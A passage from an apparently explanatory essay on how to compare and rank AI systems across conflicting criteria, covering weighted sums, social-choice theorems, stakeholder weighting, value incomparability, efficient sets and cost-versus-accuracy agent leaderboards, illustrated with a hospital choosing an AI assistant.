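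Ignoring the size of differences can remove the whole reason for preferring a system. The patients in the hospital example gave a weight of 0.5 to acceptable replies, 0.3 to serious errors and 0.2 to the language gap. Suppose each measure casts a vote with that weight. A beats B on replies, worth 0.5, and B beats A on errors and the gap, together also worth 0.5. The other two pairs also split evenly, so all three assistants tie. With values instead of votes, B came first with 0.57, ahead of C with 0.50 and A with 0.45. B's rate of acceptable replies is only four percentage points lower than A's, and it makes half as many serious errors.

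One argument for voting is that it limits the influence of extreme results, a few of which can decide an average. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) treated each test question as a voter and compared systems by how often one scored higher than the other. In 296 older evaluations of language systems, the choice between this method, the average and the median changed which system came first about 30% of the time. They argue that evaluators should be reluctant to call a system better if it does worse on most of the questions.

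But a system might do slightly worse on many easy questions and much better on a few hard ones. Peyrard and colleagues answer that if the hard questions matter more, the test should contain more of them. That is reasonable for test questions, which researchers can add, but less helpful for the hospital, which can't give lethal errors more weight by finding new kinds of accuracy to measure.

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when differences within each measure are meaningful but nobody can compare them across measures. Suppose an evaluator takes the formal logic results and subtracts each model's time in seconds from its accuracy. Qwen1.5 scores higher than GPT-4 if accuracy is a fraction (0.17 to 0.16), but GPT-4 scores higher if accuracy is a percentage (64.5 to 48.7). Only the units have changed, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice until someone decides how many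 points of accuracy a second is worth.

Once someone does, the conflict disappears. A weighted sum on fixed scales always gives a consistent ranking. It ranks a system higher if it is better on every measure, lets several measures influence the result, and compares two systems using only their own results. But the scales must stay fixed. When the hospital rescaled its results to run from the worst assistant to the best, adding the expensive assistant D changed the choice between B and C, just as adding a model can under mean win rate.

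Many benchmarks average percentages from different tasks, but sharing a unit does not make the scores comparable. If models score between 20% and 90% on one task and between 85% and 90% on another, the first task will largely determine how they rank on the average. Zhang and Hardt add that even if the scores are spread similarly, one task may be easier to improve on than another, so an average rewards developers for working on the easier one.

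Some evaluators may be able to compare levels of quality across measures but not exact differences. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) proposes that scientists grade theories on each criterion instead of ranking them. A hospital could likewise grade two serious errors per 1,000 replies as "acceptable" and a cost of 52 cents as "poor". If it defines each grade in advance, adding an assistant cannot change the others' grades. It still has to decide that "poor" on cost is comparable with "poor" on errors, though this is a coarser judgement than comparing exact differences.

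In a few cases, an exchange rate has a factual basis. Okasha and Morreau both discuss the Akaike Information Criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of the same data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, as a measure of fit, and subtracts one unit for each adjustable parameter. Under certain assumptions, that rate corrects for how much a model's fit to existing data overstates its fit to new data. Fit and simplicity are comparable here because both matter for prediction.

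If a hospital cared about missed urgent messages and long telephone waits only because they harm patients' health, it could find a similar rate between them. Serious errors and money have no such common outcome. The hospital can still choose a rate between them, but other hospitals can choose differently, and many rates would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Okasha's solution to the lack of an acceptable formula therefore still leaves Kuhn's problem of having too many to choose from.

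## Combining the judgements of groups that disagree

The hospital's clinicians, managers and patients each preferred a different assistant. These were their totals, with the average and the lowest for each assistant:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | **0.60** | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Managers | 0.27 | 0.58 | **0.70** |
| Patients | 0.45 | **0.57** | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.44 | **0.56** | 0.51 |
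| Lowest | 0.27 | **0.53** | 0.32 |

If each group votes only for its favourite, the result is a three-way tie. The other obvious rules all choose B. It has the highest average score, and its lowest score from any group, 0.53, is higher than either rival's lowest. It also beats each rival in a majority vote, because managers and patients prefer it to A, and clinicians and patients prefer it to C. With these figures, the hospital can buy B without deciding which rule is right.

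Sometimes the choice of system depends on how the groups' judgements are combined. Suppose clinicians and managers each give system X a total of 0.9 and patients give it 0.2, while all three groups give system Y 0.6. X has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.60, and wins a majority vote, but Y has the better worst case, 0.6 to 0.2. Choosing X means accepting that a gain of 0.3 for each of two groups makes up for a loss of 0.4 for the patients.

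### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favour averages over worst cases. Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, lists its three conditions. For the hospital, they would be:

- Each group's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the group has a utility for every outcome.
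- The hospital's own preferences meet the same conditions.
- If every group finds two gambles equally good, so does the hospital.

The hospital's utility must then be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities: *U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃. If the hospital also sides with any group whose preference no other group opposes, all the weights are positive.

Because the hospital is indifferent whenever all the groups are, its utility can depend only on theirs. If a system Z swaps X's totals for clinicians and patients, it has totals of 0.2 for clinicians and 0.9 for managers and patients. For each group, an even chance of X or Z is worth the midpoint of its two totals, which is 0.55 for clinicians, 0.90 for managers and 0.55 for patients. The hospital's utility for the gamble must also be the midpoint of its utilities for X and Z. A weighted sum always meets this requirement, while the worst-case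 rule fails it because the lowest total is 0.2 for both X and Z but 0.55 for the gamble.

Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, reached the same formula by rewriting Arrow's conditions with utilities in place of rankings. Many rules meet the new conditions when everyone knows each option's outcome. When outcomes are uncertain and only each group's expected utility counts, weighted sums are the only rules that meet them.

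The theorem doesn't specify the groups' weights or a common unit for their utilities. X wins if the three groups have equal weights, but Y wins if patients have more than 0.43 of the total weight.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a supplier can afford to improve its assistant or cut the price, but not both. Clinicians want the contract because they expect the improvement, and managers want it because they expect the price cut. At least one group will be disappointed, so their agreement is a poor reason to sign the contract.

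### Comparing one group's gain with another's

Kirkwood illustrates the lack of a common unit with a host who has two guests but only one pot. One guest rates coffee 6 out of 10, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3. The other rates hot chocolate 8, tea 7 and coffee 6. Coffee has the highest total, with 12 points to 11 for each of the others. But one guest may give a 1 to a drink he would just about accept, while the other keeps scores of 1 to 3 for drinks she would never touch. Careful questions can reduce this ambiguity, but the host still has to judge which scores mean the same thing.

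The hospital's totals have the same problem. Each group's scale runs from 0, for the worst result on every attribute, to 1, for the best. Adding the totals treats moving from worst to best as equally valuable to all three groups. Multiplying all the managers' totals by three would represent their preferences just as well, but C would then have the highest sum, 2.92 to B's 2.84.

Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of comparison in 1970: comparing how much people gain, and comparing how well off they are. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that different rules need different kinds:

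| Rule | What someone must compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Sum or average | Gains and losses |
| Best worst case | Levels (which group is worse off) |
| Majority vote | Nothing |

Suppose patients turn out to be better off than everyone thought, and the hospital adds 0.5 to their totals for both X and Y. X's lead in the sum doesn't change. But X's lowest total is now 0.7 and Y's is 0.6, so X also has the better worst case.

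Many economists, including Lionel Robbins, have doubted that such comparisons mean anything, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that we make them all the time, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. We estimate how someone with that friend's tastes and history would react, and the estimate can be meaningful even though it may be wrong. He admits that he could not tell how much the admirers of very obscure abstract art enjoy it, but a hospital mostly has to compare more ordinary things, such as illness, overtime and money.

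Harsanyi also shows that two comparisons of levels are enough to fix a common unit. Suppose an ethics board judges that managers at 0 are as well off as patients at 0.5, and that managers at 1 are as well off as patients at 0.7. The managers' range then equals only 0.2 of the patients' range. If these were the only two groups, the hospital's choice would change from C to B. With the original totals, C scores 1.20 and B scores 1.15, but after multiplying the managers' totals by 0.2, C scores 0.64 and B scores 0.69.

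Another objection is that utilities based on gambles partly measure attitudes to risk. Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls argued that these attitudes have no moral significance. A cautious group would give up a middling assistant only for a high chance of the best one, so the middling assistant gets a high utility from that group and does better in the sum. The hospital avoided this by asking about swings instead of gambles. But Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the groups' totals only if those totals predict how each group would choose between gambles.

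### Equal results and equal chances

Harsanyi's condition about indifference is stronger than it looks. Applying the earlier test for additive independence to two groups instead of two attributes shows why. In the first gamble, there is an even chance that both groups get 1 or both get 0. In the second, one group gets 1 and the other gets 0, with an even chance of which group gets the 1. Each group's chances are the same in both gambles, so the condition requires the hospital to be indifferent between them. But the groups always end up equal in the first gamble and never in the second, and Keeney notes that someone might prefer the first as fairer.

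The multiplicative formula for attributes can be adapted to reflect this preference. Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, show that under certain conditions a group's utility function must take one of a few special forms. In Kirkwood's version, these forms are the weighted sum and the multiplicative form, with the groups' utilities replacing those of the attributes. Each group's *k* is now the value of satisfying that group completely and the others not at all. If the *k*s add up to less than 1, the formula rewards equality.

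The reward can be small. If each of the three groups has a *k* of 0.2, X still beats Y by 0.54 to 0.49. Y wins only if *k* is below about 0.05, meaning that fully satisfying one group alone is worth less than a twentieth as much as fully satisfying all three. A hospital determined not to leave patients at 0.2 would do better to set a minimum.

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution also favours balance. It multiplies each group's gain over what it would have without an agreement. If every group starts from 0, Y beats X by 0.216 to 0.162. Changing one group's unit doesn't change the ranking, because tripling the managers' totals, for example, triples every product. However, the result depends on where each group starts, and Kirkwood points out that one of Nash's conditions brings back a comparison between people, since it requires equal utilities for everyone when their bargaining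 positions are symmetrical.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised a different objection, about equal *chances*. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with two patients who need the same donated kidney equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a fair lottery is better than giving the kidney to one of them outright. But exactly one patient gets the kidney either way. If it doesn't matter which one, every outcome of the lottery is as good as giving the kidney to the first patient. A hospital that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions must therefore be indifferent between holding the lottery and giving the first patient the kidney outright. The multiplicative formula doesn't avoid this objection, because it also ranks gambles by their average utility.

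Two AI assistants could differ in this way. When two messages are equally urgent, one assistant might order them alphabetically by surname and the other at random. The average waiting time would be the same, but patients with surnames late in the alphabet, such as Young, would have good reason to prefer the second assistant.

The philosopher John Broome responds by treating fairness as part of the outcome, since losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but say it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes. An evaluator can at least make "breaks ties fairly" an attribute, so that random order earns some credit.

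### Weights from a survey

These theories assume that someone has already found out what each group wants. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes a benchmark design called H-Bench that would get this information from conjoint surveys. The surveys would provide a "part-worth", or estimated value, for each level of each attribute, such as a price of 2 cents. H-Bench would then calculate a score as follows:

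1. For each group *h* and attribute *k*, add up the part-worths of all the attribute's levels to get *u*ₕₖ.
2. Turn this sum into a weight, *w*ₕₖ = *g*(*u*ₕₖ), where *g* is an increasing function such as the exponential.
3. Average the weights over the groups, giving each group an importance *a*ₕ: *w*ₖ = Σ*a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ / Σ*a*ₕ.
4. Multiply the system's result on each attribute by *w*ₖ and add up the products.

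The full version also includes a network through which measures and groups influence one another, and it updates its weights as new surveys come in. In its final formula, a number for each group's position in the network replaces *a*ₕ. The paper reports no data. It suggests population size or institutional priority as a basis for *a*ₕ but leaves the choice open, and someone would also have to decide how strong the network's connections are.

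The first step doesn't work, because it gives every attribute the same weight under zero-sum coding, a common convention in conjoint analysis that centres each attribute's part-worths on 0. Suppose the patients' part-worths are −2, 0 and 2 for 80%, 90% and 100% acceptable replies, and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for prices of 12, 7 and 2 cents. Going from the worst level to the best matters four times as much for replies as for price, but both sets of part-worths add up to 0, as they always do under this coding. The exponential function then gives every attribute a weight of 1, whatever people said in the survey. Another function that Waggoner suggests, which replaces negative numbers with 0, gives every attribute a weight of 0.

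Other conventions can give replies more weight only because the survey asked about more levels. If the worst level counts as 0, the part-worths for replies are 0, 2 and 4, which add up to 6. With five evenly spaced levels, they would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10.

Waggoner notes that adding a constant to all of an attribute's part-worths doesn't change what they represent. It does change their sum, so the sum can't measure how much people care about the attribute. Conjoint researchers normally use the range, which is the best part-worth minus the worst. In this example the ranges are 4 and 1, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 under any of these conventions. H-Bench could easily adopt the range, but it would also have to drop the exponential, which would otherwise turn a ratio of 4 to 1 into about 20 to 1.

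### Systems that take instructions from several groups

An AI system can also combine people's preferences itself while it is running. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model such a system as a social choice function, *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, where *X* is a user's request, each *P* is one group's stated preferences, and *Y* is the response. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want it to feature them prominently.

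This makes it possible to measure how well a system treats each group. One proposed test, participation, requires that a group never get a worse response because it stated its preferences. The hospital could run 200 messages through an assistant with and without the patients' instructions and ask patients which replies they prefer. An assistant that ignored the instructions would pass if its replies never varied, because nobody would be worse off. If its replies varied at random, patients would prefer the version with their instructions about half the time. The hospital should therefore check whether patients prefer that version clearly more than half the time. Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried their tests on a real system.

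They also suggest checking whether a system disregards the same group over a long period, which matters for the choice between X and Y. If the hospital makes three decisions like X and a different group loses each time, every group averages 0.67, which is better than the 0.6 they would get from Y. But if patients lose every time, they average only 0.2.

An experiment by Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, suggests how easily a list of groups can affect an evaluation. SEED-SET is a method for finding scenarios in which to test an autonomous system. In this experiment, each scenario placed local energy sources on a simulated electricity network. A language model compared the results in pairs, looking for a fair compromise between four groups:

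| Group | What it cares about |
|---|---|
| Policymakers | Even voltage, service to underserved areas |
| Community advocate | Even voltage, service to underserved areas |
| Market operators | Cost |
| Utility operators | Resilience, and in one version also cost |

When the utility operators listed cost too, the search settled on scenarios with much lower costs and much worse service to underserved areas. Nobody had said how much cost mattered, and the language model may have treated each mention like a vote.

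The groups were only descriptions in a prompt, so the experiment is evidence about how a language model compromises between groups, not about what real utility operators want. It is still a good reason not to give a model a list of stakeholders without weights and ask for a balanced verdict.

### Who sets the groups' weights

Even when every group gets equal weight, the result depends on how someone divides people into groups. If the hospital's finance, IT and operations managers counted as three groups with the same preferences, C would win, just as it did when the managers' totals were multiplied by three.

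Keeney describes two ways to set the weights. An outsider, whom he calls a "benevolent dictator", can choose them, or the groups can agree on them. Either way, whoever sets the weights answers trade-off questions like those used for attributes. Suppose the hospital's board thinks that raising the patients' score from 0 to 0.4 would be as good as raising the managers' from 0 to 1, and that raising the patients' score from 0 to 0.6 would be as good as raising the clinicians' from 0 to 1. The weights are then 0.5 for patients, 0.3 for clinicians and 0.2 for managers, and B comes first with 0.56, followed by C with 0.49 and A with 0.46. Keeney admits that these questions are hard and that the groups may never agree on the answers.

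Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to set the weights, such as a council that deliberates with advice from experts. They fear that developers could otherwise use technical arguments to override what the public wants. This worry is reasonable, and developers also have an interest in the result. But someone still has to decide who sits on the council and how it votes, which is part of the original problem.

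The hospital can avoid much of this argument by checking how much the weights would have to change for B to lose. If the other two groups share the remaining weight equally, C wins only if managers get more than 54% of the total, and A wins only if clinicians get more than 75%. Few people would defend giving either group that much weight, so the hospital can choose B without agreeing on exact weights.

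### Reasons to exaggerate

So far the groups have reported their preferences honestly. SEED-SET explicitly assumes that people do, but Kirkwood warns that they may conceal what they want. The hospital's managers have a reason to do this, because if they claim a weight of 0.8 on cost instead of 0.4, and reduce their other weights in proportion, C's average rises to 0.57 and beats B's 0.56.

The other groups can do the same. If every group gives its favourite assistant a 1 and the other two a 0, all three assistants get the same average. The hospital then learns only which assistant each group likes best, and can no longer see that B is a good compromise.

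Voting doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options, someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter always decides the result. (This applies to rules that don't use chance.)

Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, propose a recommender system in which a separate AI agent represents each stakeholder and a voting rule combines the agents' suggestions. They would hide each agent's preferences from the others, because seeing how others vote can affect strategy. Secrecy would make it harder for the hospital's managers to work out that 0.8 is enough, but they could still give 1 to C and 0 to the others.

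Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median when groups must agree on a single number, such as a safety limit. Suppose clinicians would allow 4 serious errors per 1,000 replies, managers 3 and patients 1. The average is 2.67, and patients could lower it to 2.33 by claiming that they would allow none. The median is 3 whether patients say 1 or 0. They could change it only by naming a limit above 3, which would move it further from what they want. However, the median also does not reflect how strongly patients object to a limit of 3.

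The hospital can also make exaggeration embarrassing by converting each group's weights into trade-offs and publishing them. The managers' original weights implied that avoiding a serious error was worth $10. If they raised their weight on cost to 0.8, that figure would fall to $1.67, and they would have to defend it to the patients.

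## Handling values that may not be comparable

The managers could defend or revise a figure such as $1.67 per serious error. A patient might object to any figure, arguing that no sum of money measures an injury. If the patient is right, totals such as 0.57 and 0.50 may be more precise than the values they combine.

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable, on the usual definition, if neither is better and they are not equally good. Things without a common unit can still be easy to rank. There may be no common unit for privacy and speed, but an assistant that publishes every patient's records to save a second is clearly worse than one that doesn't.

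Chang also argues that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. This is close to Geach's point that "good" needs a noun. One assistant can be a better reader of urgent messages than another but a worse use of the hospital's budget, so the question of which is better has no answer until someone says which respect they mean. Sometimes the consideration doesn't apply to one of the options. For example, a speech recogniser can't be compared with an image generator by the share of spoken words each transcribes correctly. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and thinks they matter little, because nobody who needs a transcript would consider using an image generator.

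### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the best-known argument for incomparability with someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal, because a slightly improved legal career still wouldn't be clearly better than the musical one.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to help write to bereaved families. Candid explains more fully what happened, and Gentle is more comforting. The argument then has four steps:

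1. Candid is neither better nor worse than Gentle for this job.
2. A version of Candid that works one second faster is better than Candid.
3. The faster Candid is still not better than Gentle.
4. If Candid and Gentle were equally good, anything better than Candid would also be better than Gentle. Step 3 denies this, so they are not equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raiffa later co-wrote the five tests for a list of attributes.

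The argument is a problem for leaderboards that show close systems as tied. If Candid ties with Gentle, and Gentle ties with the faster Candid, then the two versions of Candid must also tie, even though everyone agrees that the faster one is better.

### Four explanations

Raz's own explanation is that the options are incomparable. According to Boot's *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (2008), Raz holds that reason cannot guide the choice between them. There are still good reasons for choosing either, so a hospital that picks Gentle has not made a mistake.

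Chang thinks the usual definition of incomparability overlooks a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she starts with a sculptor so poor that Mozart is clearly more creative, then considers a series of slightly better sculptors ending with Michelangelo, each a small improvement in one respect on the last. Chang finds it implausible that one such step could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. If none does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, warns that this argument comes close to the fallacy of concluding that everyone is bald because one more hair never stops a man being bald.

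John Broome compares "better" with "redder". Some purplish reds are neither clearly redder nor clearly less red than a reddish orange. He argues that "better" has borderline cases too, and that apparent incomparability is only vagueness. A vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, or "sharpenings". One option is definitely better if it is better on every sharpening, and if the sharpenings disagree, it is indeterminate which is better. Broome once relied on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he now accepts that the principle has counterexamples. In one from Luke Elson, Elson wants to visit a large country and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France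 is definitely better than Ireland for him, and therefore definitely large, but France is only borderline large.

Broome's other argument for vagueness uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French. As the journey becomes safer, the case for leaving grows steadily stronger. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. If the options were strictly incomparable over some range of risks, their relation would stay the same throughout that range. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle.

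Chang's *Hard Choices* objects that if the comparison were merely indeterminate, it would be rational to settle it arbitrarily, which doesn't explain why such choices are hard. The objection has some force for choosing a career but less for choosing software, where many buyers would be content to toss a coin.

Chang argues that people can have all the information they need and still judge that neither option is better. For example, you might taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge that neither tastes better to you. You might judge the same after adding cream to the pie, even though the cream improved it. The simplest explanation would be that one option is better and you don't know which, but that doesn't fit this case because you are the authority on what tastes better to you.

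An evaluator who can't choose between the assistants after 200 test messages should first suspect that they don't know enough. If more testing would settle which assistant is better, the hospital should do it. If the hospital could read every letter that Candid and Gentle would ever write and still couldn't choose, a larger sample wouldn't help. The hospital might still not know some truth about how candour compares with comfort, and no test of the assistants could rule that out.

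The explanations have different consequences for a complete ranking, one that places every pair of systems in order or declares them equal:

| Explanation | Is there a correct complete ranking? |
|---|---|
| The systems are incomparable | No |
| They are on a par | No, because "on a par" is neither an order nor a tie |
| "Better" is vague | Each sharpening may give one, but no single one is correct |
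| We don't know which is better | Yes, but we don't know it |

Rabinowicz considers all the preference orderings that a reasonable person could have. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and two options are on a par if some reasonable orderings favour one and some favour the other. Broome's sharpenings and the economist Amartya Sen's older "intersection approach" lead to much the same procedure. An evaluator can therefore accept the rankings that all reasonable orderings share and leave the rest open, without settling the dispute over which explanation is true.

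### Removing dominated systems

The evaluator can start by removing dominated systems, which doesn't require weights. People only have to agree on which direction is better for each attribute. The remaining systems form the efficient set.

In the hospital's choice between assistants A, B and C, this removes none of them, because A writes the most acceptable replies and C is best on everything else. Even D, which cost 52 cents a reply, stays in. No other assistant dominates it, because it writes more acceptable replies than B and C and makes fewer serious errors than A. Being in the efficient set is a weak recommendation, since D comes first on the hospital's scales only if cost gets less than half a percent of the weight.

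A system is efficient if no other system is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. This test rules out fewer systems as an evaluation covers more attributes. If chance alone decided how ten systems ranked on each attribute, an average of about 2.9 would be efficient with two attributes, 5.1 with three, 6.9 with four and 9.4 with seven, the number in the original HELM. Real systems that do well on one attribute often do well on others, which makes the efficient set smaller. But an evaluation that covers many conflicting attributes can usually reject very few systems without weighting the attributes.

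Evaluators can still learn from the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared three methods of training neural networks on eight test problems, by final performance and by speed. If one method was better on performance and another on speed, they left the pair unranked for that problem. They then measured how typical each problem's partial ranking was of the whole set. The least typical ranking came from a small network of an older type, trained on *War and Peace*. On that problem the simplest method beat the two meant to improve on it, a result that an average over the eight problems would have hidden.

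### Trying every reasonable set of weights

The next step is to find which orderings hold under every reasonable set of weights. On the hospital's scales, the values for acceptable replies were 0.70 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. On every other attribute, C was best and A was worst.

B is 0.20 behind A on acceptable replies and ahead on everything else, by at least 0.40. Suppose replies get a weight of *w*. The worst case for B is that all the remaining weight goes to serious errors, where its lead is smallest. B still beats A if 0.40 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.20 × *w*, which is true whenever *w* is less than two-thirds. The same method for the other pairs gives these results:

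| Weight on acceptable replies | What is certain, whatever the other weights |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | C first, B second, A third |
| 0.25 to 0.54 | B and C both beat A |
| 0.55 to 0.57 | B beats A |
| 0.58 to 0.66 | B is first |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | A and B both beat C |
| Over 0.75 | A first, B second, C third |

This is useful only if people can agree on some limits for the weights. The clinicians gave replies a weight of 0.8, the patients 0.5 and the managers 0.3. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is reasonable, the order within each of the three pairs depends on the weights chosen. But suppose the clinicians reconsider how many good replies a serious error is worth, and all the groups agree on a weight between 0.45 and 0.65 for replies and at most 0.1 for cost. B then ranks first under every set of weights they accept, although its lead over C can be as small as 0.005.

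The limits are value judgements too. Wide limits may leave every pair unranked, and someone who wants a particular result can choose limits narrow enough to produce it. An evaluator should publish the limits and say who agreed to them.

Rabinowicz shows that the range of totals each system could get is not enough to summarise the results. Across all possible weights, B's total runs from 0.50 to 0.70. Suppose a new version of B makes slightly fewer serious errors, which raises its value on that attribute from 0.60 to 0.65. Its total has the same range, but it is better than B whenever errors have any weight. The evaluator therefore has to compare the two systems under the same weights each time.

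### Accuracy and cost in AI agents

Efficient sets are especially useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can vary enormously in cost. An agent is a language model plus a "scaffold", which is the prompts, tools and control program that let the model act. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. The paper reports accuracy and cost side by side and marks the efficient agents for each benchmark.

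Their test for efficiency is stricter than dominance, because a user can divide tasks between two agents. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task, another solves 60% at $9, and a third solves 48% at $5. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but a user who splits the tasks evenly between those two gets 50% solved for the same $5. The researchers also counted using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing, as an option, because otherwise the cheapest agent would always be efficient, however bad it was.

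On average, less than a third of the models were efficient on a given benchmark. The most expensive model was efficient on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model from Google, was efficient on seven and OpenAI's GPT-5 on four. A buyer who looks only at accuracy could waste a lot of money. On a test of using websites, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and one that ran on GPT-5 with a different scaffold cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason more either left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

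A model's place in the efficient set can change even if the model doesn't. Claude Opus 4.1 was efficient on one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but on three when they counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Prices can also change quickly, as when OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after releasing it.

Two attributes are also too few for some purposes. A web agent gets zero for a task whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number while trying. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. If a cautious agent costs a little more than a reckless one and is a little less accurate, the reckless one dominates it, and a buyer who follows the chart will reject the safer product. Comparing agents by dominance avoids disputes about weights, but it still requires a complete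 list of attributes.

Identifying the efficient set also depends on accurate measurements. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed 58,197 records from the leaderboard, covering seven benchmarks. Each step up the efficient set means paying more for higher measured accuracy, but in 27 of 35 steps the data were insufficient to establish that the more expensive agent was really more accurate. Reported costs differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each of the leaderboard's benchmarks includes only two scaffolds. Adding a third might change which models are efficient. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that paying more often adds little accuracy, but weaker evidence about which particular agents to rule out.

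### Counting only completed tasks

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, also remove dominated models before weighting the rest. They measure energy, money or time per successfully completed task, including the resources used in failed attempts, whereas evaluators often report these per request.

Comparing models by energy per completed task can give a very different result from comparing them by energy per step, because small errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and succeeds only if every step is right. A model that gets 95% of steps right succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it needs 2.8 attempts per success on average. A model that gets 99% right succeeds with probability 0.82 and needs 1.2 attempts. If the less reliable model uses a tenth of the energy per step, its tenfold advantage per step falls to about fourfold per completed task.

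In general, a model with reliability *ρ* that uses *r* units of a resource per step needs *rL*/*ρ*ᴸ units per completed task of *L* steps. For a less reliable model *a* and a more reliable model *b*, the two are level at

*L* = ln(*r*_b/*r*_a) / ln(*ρ*_b/*ρ*_a)

In the example, the less reliable model uses less energy up to about 56 steps, and the more reliable model uses less on anything longer. The crossover point differs for each resource. If the less reliable model also takes a fifth of the time per step, it loses its advantage in time at 39 steps. The less reliable model therefore dominates up to 39 steps, because it is better on both energy and time, and the more reliable model dominates beyond 56. Evaluators only have to decide whether energy or time matters more between 39 and 56 steps, where the less reliable model uses less energy but takes longer.

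Siraj and Barbati tried this on 15 open-weight models from five developers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They used two kinds of artificial task, each up to 150 steps long. In one, the model kept the running total of a customer's order. In the other, it had to choose the correct action on a customer's account at each step. Each model did 15 tasks of each kind while the researchers measured the energy the graphics card used.

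The first screen compared reliability, energy and time per step, and removed four models for the order task and five for the account task. On 20-step order tasks, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as the 27-billion-parameter model. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. On the harder account task, the largest model used the least energy from about 50 or 60 steps onwards. The formula's prediction was within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 observed crossovers.

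The pilot supports the idea that the best model depends on task length. It is weaker evidence that the formula can predict new results, since Siraj and Barbati tested the predictions on the same runs they used to estimate reliability. The screen also treats estimates as exact. In the account task, it removed Qwen3 8B because Llama 3.1 8B seemed slightly more reliable (95.3% against 94.8% per step) and slightly cheaper to run. With 15 runs each, that gap in reliability could easily be chance. Qwen3 8B later completed at least one 50-step task, while Llama 3.1 8B completed none. The screen had removed two of the six models that completed any task of that length. An evaluator would do better to remove a model only when there is clear evidence that another one dominates it.

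When several models survive, Siraj and Barbati scale each resource from the worst surviving model to the best and apply weights. They illustrate this with invented figures for a 60-step task. Call the three surviving models Large, Medium and Small:

| Model | Energy (Wh) | Cost (cents) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32.4 | 243 | 219 |
| Medium | 24.1 | 132 | 230 |
| Small | 22.4 | 93 | 560 |

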